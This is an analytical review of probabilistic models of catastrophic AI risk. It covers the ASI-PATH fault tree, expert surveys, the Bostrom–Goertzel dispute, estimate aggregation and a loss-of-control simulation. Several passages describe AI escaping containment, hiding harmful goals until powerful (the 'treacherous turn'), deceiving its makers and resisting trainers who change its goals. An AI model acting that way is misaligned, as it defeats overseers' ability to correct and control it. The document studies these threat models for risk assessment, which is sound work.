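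Below the takeoff limits, the tree separates hard takeoffs from soft ones. Each can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, which makes six end nodes (boxes with no further causes beneath them). An OR gate correctly joins the two types of takeoff, but the usual formula for the gate does not apply, because it assumes independent causes and a single takeoff cannot be both hard and soft. If there is a 20% chance of a hard takeoff that nobody limits and a 30% chance of a soft one, the total is 50%, whereas the usual formula would give 44%.

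Barrett and Baum considered the objection that one of the six nodes, a soft takeoff through more hardware, seems unlikely. An AI that could get more hardware than its designers intended might be able to get most of the world's hardware at once. They kept the node because an analyst can always give it a low probability.

Containment of a superintelligence fails if developers don't try to contain it or if the AI gets past their containment. Developers might not try because they don't know how, expect containment to fail, or want the AI to gain the advantage.

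### Thirty ways to fail at safe goals

Barrett and Baum were least confident about the fourth condition and called this part of the model exploratory. They began with three lines of thinking about how people could make an AI's goals safe.

Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof, before anyone starts the AI, that its safety measures are correct, for example that its goals will stay the same as it improves itself. A proof would not guarantee safety, and waiting for one could delay the launch. Others, such as Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, preferred to guide the AI with rewards and punishments as it grows, much as parents raise a child. This needs no proof and could allow an earlier launch, but it works only in a soft takeoff, because in a hard one people have no time to guide the AI. Supporters of proofs also warned that an AI trained this way might seem safe and then behave differently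 outside its training environment. The third line of thinking covers any other approach.

The same five types of failure appear under each line of thinking:

- No attempt: nobody tries the approach.
- Theory failure: the idea itself is wrong, as when designers choose a goal that turns out to be dangerous.
- Implementation failure: the idea is sound, but a coding error or hardware fault spoils it.
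- Adversary failure: a rogue team member, a competitor, a misguided government or another AI interferes.
- Other failure.

Each type of failure can happen before or during takeoff. Three lines of thinking, five types of failure and two times give 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 end nodes. To avoid drawing the same boxes repeatedly, Barrett and Baum used modules, which work like subroutines. Module X contains the five types of failure and module Y contains the two times, with an OR gate in each.

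The three lines of thinking need an AND gate above them. The second is defined as guidance without proofs, so no project can follow both it and the first. With an OR gate, "no attempt" at just one of them would be enough for failure, so human attempts to make the goals safe could never succeed.

Suppose a project relies on proofs alone. The two "no attempt" nodes under proofs then have a probability of zero, which leaves eight ways to fail. If each has an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The other two lines are certain to fail because nobody tries them, so the whole branch also has a 34% chance of failing. If the project added an independent backup from the third line with the same 34% chance of failing, the branch's chance of failing would drop to about 11%.

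Theory failure and implementation failure correspond to Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures, which are hard to tell apart when an AI learns from examples. This matters less with an OR gate, because either failure is enough to produce the outcome above it. If a network learns to detect cloudy days instead of tanks, the analyst can put that failure in either box without changing the total risk, as long as it goes in only one. An analyst who entered the same 10% risk in both boxes and treated them as independent would get 19%.

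The same gate is less suitable for failures that need two causes together. The blackout described earlier required both a missing rule and a criminal's interference, but module X joins design mistakes and adversaries with an OR gate, so either one alone would count as a failure. An analyst would have to add a new box for the combination.

### The undecided gates

Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of this branch, organised by safety measure instead of by type of failure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals that survive self-improvement, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. They could also take further measures during takeoff. The branch includes no measures for the period after takeoff, because Barrett and Baum assumed that humans could not correct a superintelligence.

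This version has two gates marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knew which measures a safe AI needs. One gate joins the failures of the four built-in measures, and the other joins the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff. If any one of the four built-in measures can keep the AI safe, it becomes unsafe only when all four fail, so the first gate is AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate is OR.

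Suppose each of the four measures fails half the time and the failures are independent. All four then fail in 0.5⁴, or 6%, of cases, and at least one fails in 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. This gap comes from the structure of the tree, so better estimates of how often each measure fails would not close it. If the measures taken during takeoff also fail half the time, the two gates together give four possible results.

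| Joining the four built-in measures | Joining these to measures during takeoff | Chance that goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3% |
| OR | AND | 47% |
| AND | OR | 53% |
| OR | OR | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggested giving each combination a probability. With equal weights, the average is 50%, which is close to two of the answers and far from the other two. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, warns against reducing this kind of uncertainty to one number, because it comes from ignorance rather than chance. He proposes three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the four built-in measures, the AI is unsafe under either gate if all four fail (6%) and safe under either gate if all four work (6%). The remaining 88% is ignorance, because the outcome depends on which gate is correct.

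Barrett and Baum's own examples suggest that the fault tree may need both AND and OR gates. They wrote that safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, and that an AI open to training may need neither. Developers would then need either openness to training or goals that are both safe and stable. If each measure independently fails half the time, the chance of failure is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. But openness and stability may conflict, because an AI that firmly keeps its goals might resist trainers who want to change them. In that case the measures are not independent, and achieving all four would be especially hard.

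The two versions of the branch also differ in how they treat timing. A failure before or during takeoff is enough to trigger module Y. The second version leaves open whether measures during takeoff can make up for earlier failures. If trainers find and repair a coding error while the AI is still improving itself, the error still triggers module Y, but it would not trigger an AND gate in the second version.

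The undecided gates affect how people should spend money on safety, but less than the table suggests. Suppose a funder can either cut one measure's chance of failure from 50% to 10% or cut the chance for each of the four measures from 50% to 40%.

| What the funder does | Chance of failure if one measure is enough (AND) | Chance of failure if all four are necessary (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Improves one measure greatly | 1.3% | 88.8% |
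| Improves all four slightly | 2.6% | 87.0% |

The funder should concentrate on one measure if the gate is AND and spread the money if it is OR. If both gates are equally likely, spreading the money is very slightly better, with an average risk of 44.8%. A funder who could learn the gate before choosing would have an average risk of 44.1%. Decision analysts call this difference the expected value of perfect information, and Barrett and Baum recommended it as an upper limit on what research is worth. Here, learning the gate would raise or lower the estimated risk by more than 40 percentage points, but the resulting improvement in spending would reduce the average risk by less than one point.

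### Where the five interventions attach

Barrett and Baum used influence arrows to connect five interventions to the tree.

| Intervention | Where its arrows lead | A weakness they noted |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that can steer or stop risky projects | Every end node for seed AI, and "no superintelligence containment" | They may misjudge a project, miss secret ones or have no authority abroad |
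| Encouraging safety research | All 30 end nodes for goal safety | Funders need to know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities | The three end nodes for soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced people might build an unsafe AI |
| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | "AI escapes superintelligence containment" | Even excellent containment may fail against some AIs |
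| Enforcement by other AIs | "AI escapes superintelligence containment" | The enforcing AIs must be both willing and able |

A separate arrow runs to each end node because the same intervention may work well at one node and badly at another. A review board might easily find a neuromorphic project, which could need a large dedicated laboratory, but have little power over an AI that emerges from the internet. Funding for safety research might lead developers to attempt a proof before takeoff, but there may be no time to develop a better theory once takeoff has begun.

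Because the probabilities of the six conditions are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total risk. An intervention that lowers two of the probabilities can therefore reduce the risk by more than it reduces either one. If review boards lowered both the chance of a seed AI and the chance of a containment failure by a fifth, the risk would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its former level. Confinement that lowered only the chance of a containment failure would have to lower it by 36% to reduce the risk as much.

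None of the five interventions acts on the first, fifth or sixth condition. People cannot change whether superintelligence is possible, but they might influence whether an AI improves its own goals or has something to fear. The diagram also omits some harmful effects of the interventions. Barrett and Baum warned that enhanced people might build an unsafe AI, but no arrow connects enhancement to the seed AI branch. The diagram shows enforcement only as a protection, although they gave enforcement by another AI as an example of an adversary that could make an AI's goals unsafe. They called their selection of arrows illustrative, which leaves users to fill these gaps. A user who took the diagram as complete would overestimate the benefits of enhancement and enforcement.

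### What the tree leaves out

ASI-PATH covers only AIs that reach superintelligence by improving themselves. Barrett and Baum's companion chapter has a simpler tree in which people can also build a superintelligence directly. If the direct route has a 10% chance and self-improvement has an independent 20% chance, the chance of a superintelligence is 28%, but leaving out the direct route would give only 20%. Both trees require a decisive strategic advantage, and neither covers a narrow AI that destroys essential infrastructure or an AI with only Sotala's major strategic advantage. A low result from ASI-PATH would therefore not show that the total risk from AI is low.

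The tree also has six catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". They make the tree formally complete within its subject, but an analyst who has to estimate their probabilities has no specific scenario to study.

Shared causes are a more serious problem for anyone calculating with the tree, because safeguards that look independent can fail together. If a flood disables both of the imaginary reactor's cooling systems in 0.1% of years, the yearly risk of overheating rises from 0.05% to about 0.15%.

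In ASI-PATH, the speed of the takeoff could act like the flood. A hard takeoff gives people no chance to intervene, so it weakens containment and rules out guiding the AI's goals as it grows. Suppose hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and containment and goal safety each fail 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 30% of the time in a soft one. Each then fails 60% of the time overall, and multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives a 36% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3², or 45%. An analyst can avoid the error by making the probability for goal safety depend on the outcome of the containment branch, but the diagram doesn't show that the two are related.

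Influence diagrams can represent such relations with arrows from one uncertain event to another. The arrows that Barrett and Baum described all start from interventions, but a later model, in *modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, does link uncertain events. In that model, the chance that people fail to correct a dangerous AI depends on how fast AI is progressing and on whether the AI is deceptive.

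Feedback is harder to represent, because a fault tree runs in one direction, from causes up to the top event. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI designs the next. If every new version has a 1% chance of losing its safe goals, the chance of losing them within 50 versions is about 40%. Module Y has a single box for failure during takeoff, so an analyst would have to calculate this figure separately and enter it there. People's reactions to events also create feedback. A frightening accident might lead governments to set up review boards, which would lower the chance of the next seed AI. To include this, an analyst would need to draw a new tree for each period.

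A fault tree without dates also cannot show which of two events comes first. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum described the risk as a race in which people have to develop safety measures before anyone develops a superintelligence. They recommended modeling this race with event trees, which start from the present and branch forward into possible outcomes. One of their examples has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100 in which researchers might make the crucial discovery.

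Suppose superintelligence and reliable safety measures are both certain to arrive, each independently and with equal probability in the 2030s, 2040s or 2050s. The safety measures arrive in an earlier decade than superintelligence in only a third of cases, and in the same decade in another third. Faster safety research or slower AI development would make the safety measures more likely to come first, but neither would change a fault tree that shows only whether each ever arrives.

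## Attaching probabilities to the pathways

Barrett and Baum recommended asking experts for the probabilities in a fault tree, since there were no failure records for a superintelligence. They thought this was better than treating every value as equally likely, but warned that many experts had used poor methods to make predictions about AI, such as naming a single year instead of giving probabilities for a range of years.

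### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller invited about 550 people to answer a short online questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom reported 170 replies, a response rate of 31%, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defining it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "artificial general intelligence" and similar phrases might have put off people who disliked the groups that used them.

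The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If it was built, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and 75% within 30 years. The last two columns of the table give averages, and the bad outcomes include the existential catastrophes.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance | Probability of a bad outcome | Probability of existential catastrophe |
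|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The overall date of 2040 mostly reflects the answers of participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to building such machines and supplied 42% of the replies. The median in every other group was 2048 or later. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never" when they calculated the dates. Only seven people did so for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date, and counting them would have made the 90% date later. About 18% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute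 to building such a machine, which is hard to reconcile with the only 4% who ticked "never" for the 50% date.

The 31% for bad outcomes is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected a bad outcome. It includes 13 percentage points for outcomes that are merely "on balance bad". The question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and did not mention superintelligence, although the paper's summary presents the answer as a judgement about superintelligence. A few pessimists can also raise an average considerably. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%, while the median is 5%.

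Müller and Bostrom regretted not explaining "most human professions". A machine might be able to do most occupations while most people still worked in the few it could not do.

People who thought the whole subject was confused had little reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the missing experts expected later dates, but the three who answered when pressed may differ from the 25 who still did not.

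The results of earlier polls varied greatly with the respondents and the questions. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 81% of those who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Three years later, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave machines an even chance of passing for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

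More recent surveys still disagree. A preprint posted in June 2026 cites a range of 10% to 80% for the probability of losing control of superintelligent systems, from a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department. The preprint also gives a range of 5% to 14% from other expert surveys. These figures can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2013, because the questions were different. Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their exact questionnaire to avoid this problem.

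### Turning a disagreement into numbers

A survey gives a probability without the reasoning behind it. Baum and colleagues instead started from the reasoning, entering a published argument between Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel into the ASI-PATH fault tree. The two men disagreed about three of the tree's six conditions.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight given to Bostrom |
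|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60%: the AI hides its bad goals until it is strong | 50%: the AI gives itself away before it has learned to deceive | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90%: human values are much harder to build in than simple goals | 40%: human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but learnable | 30% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95%: it protects the goals it has | 50%: superintelligent minds may come to share the same values | 90% |

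Baum and colleagues called Goertzel's answer to the treacherous turn the "sordid stumble". Goertzel argued that keeping up many lies soon becomes complicated, so an AI less intelligent than people would be caught. Baum and colleagues found this much more plausible than the treacherous turn, since the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. They added that a clumsy deceiver can still succeed if nobody is watching closely. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 supports both points, because the agents left signs that OpenAI noticed but did not act on in time.

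They set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience and multiplied the probabilities of the rest. Bostrom's figures gave a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's gave 10%. The weights in the table combine each pair of figures into a weighted average. For containment, this is 10% of Bostrom's 60% plus 90% of Goertzel's 50%, or 51%. The averages for the other two conditions are 55% and 90.5%, and the product of all three is about 25%.

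Weighting Goertzel's and Bostrom's views equally gave 26%. This agrees with the result from the chosen weights only by coincidence, because those weights favour Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the third. Raising the weight on Bostrom's view of the second condition from 30% to 90% changes the result to 39%.

Bostrom's result is about five times Goertzel's. That factor is the product of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for the goals people give the AI and 1.9 for the goals it gives itself. Containment contributes the least, so the argument about the treacherous turn, the most dramatic part of the dispute, has little effect on the result in this model. Studying how well AIs learn human values would do more to narrow the disagreement.

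Baum and colleagues chose all of these numbers themselves. They picked probabilities to match their reading of Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments, with what they described as little effort, and the weights were their own opinions. They thought that people might well never build a seed AI, which would make 25% too high, and that Bostrom and Goertzel might both be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything. They still suggested that both men would agree that the risk is major, since even 10% is a great deal. That conclusion does not follow from the model, because it depends on the conditions that Baum and colleagues had set to 100%. If the chance of a seed AI were 5%, Goertzel's result would fall from 10% to 0.5%.

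The model is more useful for explaining why the two men wanted different precautions. Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would be cut off from the world, while Goertzel thought an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people. Isolation makes containment more likely to work but may deprive the AI of the examples it needs to learn human values. Suppose isolation cuts the chance of containment failing by a fifth. On Bostrom's figures, people will probably fail to give the AI safe goals anyway, so isolation can't make that failure much more likely. Even if isolation made it certain, the risk would fall from 51% to 46%. On Goertzel's figures, if isolation raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 60%, the risk would rise from 10% to 12%. Each man's policy could therefore be right if his estimates are correct.

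### Averaging 1% and 50%

Someone who cannot decide between two experts may combine their estimates, and the method can matter as much as the estimates. If a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%.

Another method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The sceptic's odds are 1/99 and the pessimist's are 1. Their geometric mean is the square root of the two multiplied together:

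√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9%.

The two methods respond differently to extreme estimates. If the sceptic changes from 1% to one in a million, the average barely moves, from 25.5% to 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to a probability of 0.1%. The average suits somebody who believes that one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean gives very small probabilities more influence, which is sensible if the sceptic has good reasons for an estimate that small and dangerous if the sceptic made it up. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, whatever the pessimist's estimate.

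Neither method accounts for how sure the experts are. Barrett and Baum describe a Bayesian method that does, in which each expert states an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials. If the sceptic's opinion is equivalent to one catastrophe in 100 imaginary trials, and the less certain pessimist's to five in ten, adding them gives six in 110, or about 5.5%, compared with 25.5% and 9% from the other two methods.

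The result also depends on when the analyst combines the opinions. When Baum and colleagues weighted Bostrom and Goertzel equally, they averaged the two probabilities for each condition and then multiplied the averages, which gave 26%. Multiplying each person's probabilities first and then averaging the two results gives 31%. The first method allows for Bostrom being right about one condition and Goertzel about another, while the second assumes that one of them is right about everything.

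Barrett and Baum advised against combining opinions when experts start from different basic assumptions, because the combined number does not show what they disagree about. In the case of isolation, a planner given only the combined 25% would not see that the two sets of figures support opposite policies.

### Which methods deserve trust?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of disaster, from asteroids to pandemics. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. They rated each method on its rigour, how it deals with uncertainty, how useful its results are, and how easily a small research group could apply it.

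| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Average of many opinions | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Existing scientific model, adapted | High | High | High | Very low |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. It can therefore include shared causes that a fault tree leaves out, such as a fast takeoff that weakens several safeguards at once. But somebody has to fill in the tables, and when evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on the figures that person starts with.

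Even with a clear model, people can disagree about its inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on dangerous influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Averaging many opinions works if people make independent errors, since the errors then tend to cancel out. But AI researchers read the same books and attend the same conferences, so they may share biases that surveying more of them would not remove. Multiplying medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it then destroys humanity. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 50% for both. The median answer to each question is 50%, which suggests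 a total risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives total risks of 9%, 9% and 25%, and the median of those is 9%.

Barrett and Baum mentioned giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues thought this method was poorly suited to existential risk, because nobody can test a person's skill at predicting a disaster that has never happened. Experts might instead be tested on short-term AI milestones, but someone who is good at predicting next year's software may not be good at predicting an AI's motives. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think.

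Baum replied the same year. According to *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the ratings show that methods tend to give worse results the easier they are to use. He also pointed out that an analyst has to estimate both the probability of an event such as a nuclear war and the probability that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

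Baum's more practical objection was that people often don't need the probability. A precaution with no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and people in charge often learn more from the analysis than from its result. This is true, but few important precautions have no drawbacks. Isolating an AI, for example, could increase the risk, and a planner cannot judge whether to do it without at least rough estimates of how it would affect containment and the AI's goals.

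Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but argued that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this argument, as it cites evidence that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably after a few hours of training with free tools, yet few people who published estimates of existential risk reported any such training.

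### A simulation of losing control

By 2025 researchers were trying to adapt the methods of nuclear safety to existing AIs. That year Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published a framework for probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain that such methods usually assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail, which is hard for an AI that people use for almost anything.

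The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues therefore starts from features of the AI instead of a list of accidents. It sorts these features into four groups: what the AI can do, what it knows, what means of acting it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For example, an AI might be good at finding software flaws, know how power grids work and have internet access. An assessor traces how these features together could lead to a blackout, then works backwards from the blackout to find which feature is the bottleneck. The assessor also considers incompetence, since the same AI could cause a blackout by mistake while trying to protect the grid.

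Assessors place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability, and they record their assumptions. This avoids false precision, but choosing the band still requires judgment. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method robust, so their endorsement is not independent.

The June 2026 preprint gives an exact figure for the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. It calculates the probabilities on the left side with a fault tree and those on the right with an event tree.

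There are six threats, including an AI that improves itself, one that deceives its makers and one that criminals use as a weapon. For the self-improving AI, the preprint puts the threat at 15% and the chances that three barriers fail at 60% for isolation, 40% for limits on computing power and 45% for techniques that keep its goals safe. The chance of losing control along this path is

0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 ≈ 1.6%.

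The six paths add up to 12.4%.

Because all the inputs are uncertain, the preprint gives each a lowest, most likely and highest value, and uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for every input within its range, calculates the result, and does this 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The inputs are published guesses, or guesses based on them. According to the preprint's notes, the ranges often have no direct source. For example, the range for isolation rests partly on role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the inputs come from some of the same experts.

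The simulation turns ranges for the inputs into a range for the answer, and it can help identify the inputs that matter most. In this model, those inputs are the probabilities of the six threats. Setting all six to their lowest values gives an answer of 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%.

If all 23 inputs on the left side of the diagram are set to the low end of their ranges, the answer is about 4%, and if all are set to the high end, it is about 30%. Both results lie outside the range that is supposed to contain 90% of the possibilities. That range is so narrow because the simulation picks each value independently, so an input that is too high is usually offset by another that is too low. The errors of experts who share a mistaken view of AI would not cancel out in this way. Running the simulation a million times would only measure the same narrow range more precisely.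 The simulation also cannot reveal a missing threat or correct an AND gate that should have been an OR gate.

The preprint's other main result seems to be a mistake. It scores the expected severity at 1.85 out of 10 "conditional on the top event", meaning once people have lost control, and concludes that the later barriers would work well in most cases. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The score is therefore low mainly because people usually keep control, and it is no evidence that they could cope with losing it. Dividing the score by 12.8% to remove that factor gives about 14, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because the formula adds six consequences together.

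### Two frameworks for today's AI

Jackson and colleagues base much of their paper on a workshop with 22 experts, who focused on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. They compare two ways of estimating such risks, and the lead author of each is one of the paper's authors.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) proposed building a model for each of a few typical scenarios. The analyst estimates how often somebody attempts the attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows, first without AI and then with it. Suppose a gang makes 20 attempts a year to break into companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $40 million, so AI has added $30 million.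 Experts estimate such changes from the AI's scores on hacking tests, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainty in their estimates.

Krystal Jackson and others proposed a Bayesian network that covers attackers, AI and defences together. It calculates the probability that the threat crosses a preset limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the AI. Such a network grows quickly as causes are added. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

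Murray's scenario method is better at showing which step of an attack to block, while the network is designed for deciding whether a risk has become intolerable. Murray's method covers only the scenarios somebody chose, so its estimate of total risk is probably too low. That does little harm when comparing two safeguards, but a regulator who has to declare an AI safe needs to know how high the risk could be.

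Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because an analyst with ten inputs would have to estimate how closely the inputs in each of 45 pairs are related.

Evidence for the inputs is poor too. Tests show whether an AI has an ability but not how often criminals would use it, and incident reports rarely include how much the AI contributed. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to estimate what is missing. Some researchers have therefore used language models in place of experts. This costs little, but the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed, and nobody has shown that they are accurate.

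The hardest question in the workshop was how to check a model of a catastrophe. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Participants suggested testing parts of a model separately and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change, which can reveal flaws but cannot prove the model right.

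Jackson and colleagues therefore favour keeping several models and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. Two models may give different estimates of the damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which is often enough for a decision. A measure that only makes it easier to teach an AI human values lowers the risk on both the figures for Bostrom and those for Goertzel. There is no such agreement on isolating the AI, which in the example above helped on Bostrom's figures but did harm on Goertzel's.

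## How later researchers judged this literature

Few models of an AI catastrophe were available to compare in 2020. That August, McLean, Read and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, searched three academic databases for journal articles on the risks of AGI. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) reported that only 16 articles qualified, and only five of those used a model.

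### Counting the papers

The group searched for articles in English that combined a term for advanced AI, such as "artificial superintelligence" or "technological singularity", with a word such as "risk" or "safety". They got 136 results, or 97 without duplicates. Eleven of these met their criteria, and they found five more in the bibliographies of those 11.

| Method | Articles |
|---|---|
| Philosophical discussion | 8 |
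| Modelling | 5 |
| Assessment of existing laws or standards | 2 |
| Survey | 1 |

One of the five models is a calculation that Baum and colleagues based on another of the five, Barrett and Baum's fault tree, so the models were even less varied than they appear in the table.

The low total reflects the group's selection rules as well as the state of the field. McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference papers, preprints and commentaries, which ruled out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Omohundro's 2008 paper and Yampolskiy's eight-cell classification. They acknowledged that computer scientists commonly publish new research at conferences. Their 16 articles also omit Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* and Turchin and Denkenberger's classification, although both appeared in journals. Neither title contains any of the search's terms for advanced AI.

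An earlier survey, by Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2015, gives a better idea of how much people had written. It reviewed proposed measures against catastrophic risks from AGI. By McLean and colleagues' count, it cited 314 sources, of which fewer than a third were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those were not directly about AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into three groups: action by society, such as regulating research; external constraints on the AI, such as confinement; and internal constraints, such as safe goals. McLean and colleagues thought each group had serious limits and that people might need to combine them. Only Barrett and Baum's model covered all three groups.

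McLean and colleagues' most useful criticism was that only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. A formal risk assessment usually starts from a task and the people and equipment involved, so there is little to assess if the AGI has no particular task. None of the articles dealt with health care or weapons, although nine of the 45 AGI projects Baum found in 2017 had military connections.

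Members of the group then tried to fill this gap. McLean, King and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, imagined an AGI that manages road traffic. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, imagined one that flies an uncrewed combat aircraft. Both teams mapped their system as networks of tasks, people and information, then examined what would happen if a link failed. An analyst might ask, for example, what the traffic AGI would do if nobody told it that a bridge had closed. For the aircraft, Salmon and colleagues found five kinds of risk: poor performance, conflicting goals, superintelligence, too much control by the AI, and "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities by relying on a machine. These studies are more specific than most of the early work, but the analyst still has to invent the AGI, and an AGI that can redesign itself may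 not keep the links in the diagram.

McLean and colleagues also complained that authors used too many names for advanced AI, and suggested that experts agree on standard terms. Their own use of "AGI" for any AI at or above human level illustrates the problem, because it merges AGI with superintelligence, while Barrett and Baum's tree depends on the takeoff that separates the two. The word "risk" causes similar problems. A later review, *AI Risk* (2026), excluded texts that list the risks of AI without discussing what the term means.

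Finally, the group worried that officials who rely on peer-reviewed evidence might not take the subject seriously. That is a good reason to publish in journals, but peer review is a limited check on this kind of work. For example, Barrett and Baum's article passed peer review even though the containment branch of its model has an "or" where it needs an "and".

### Which premises survived

Burden and colleagues judged the literature by its arguments and collected objections to four of its early assumptions. In their account, researchers began to question the early assumptions and do more experiments after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

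| Assumption | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve suddenly | A new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of itself | Gradual progress could also end in catastrophe |
| The first superintelligence will be a single general agent | Many limited AI services could do the same work | A general agent would probably be more competitive |
| It will pursue goals | Nothing guarantees that an advanced AI will do so | AIs that pursue goals would earn more, for instance by trading shares |
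| Almost any goal would make it dangerous | Engineers do not choose designs at random | Engineers may not notice the danger in time |

The last objection comes from Ben Garfinkel, who compared AI design to aircraft design. If an aircraft has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and only one has every window closed. Yet aircraft fly with their windows closed, because engineers choose that arrangement. Similarly, even if most possible goals are dangerous, that may not be much evidence about the goals people will actually give an AI.

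The comparison is limited because anyone can see an open window, but engineers can't select against a goal that an AI conceals. Burden and colleagues pointed out that AIs might become good at deception suddenly even if they improved gradually in other ways.

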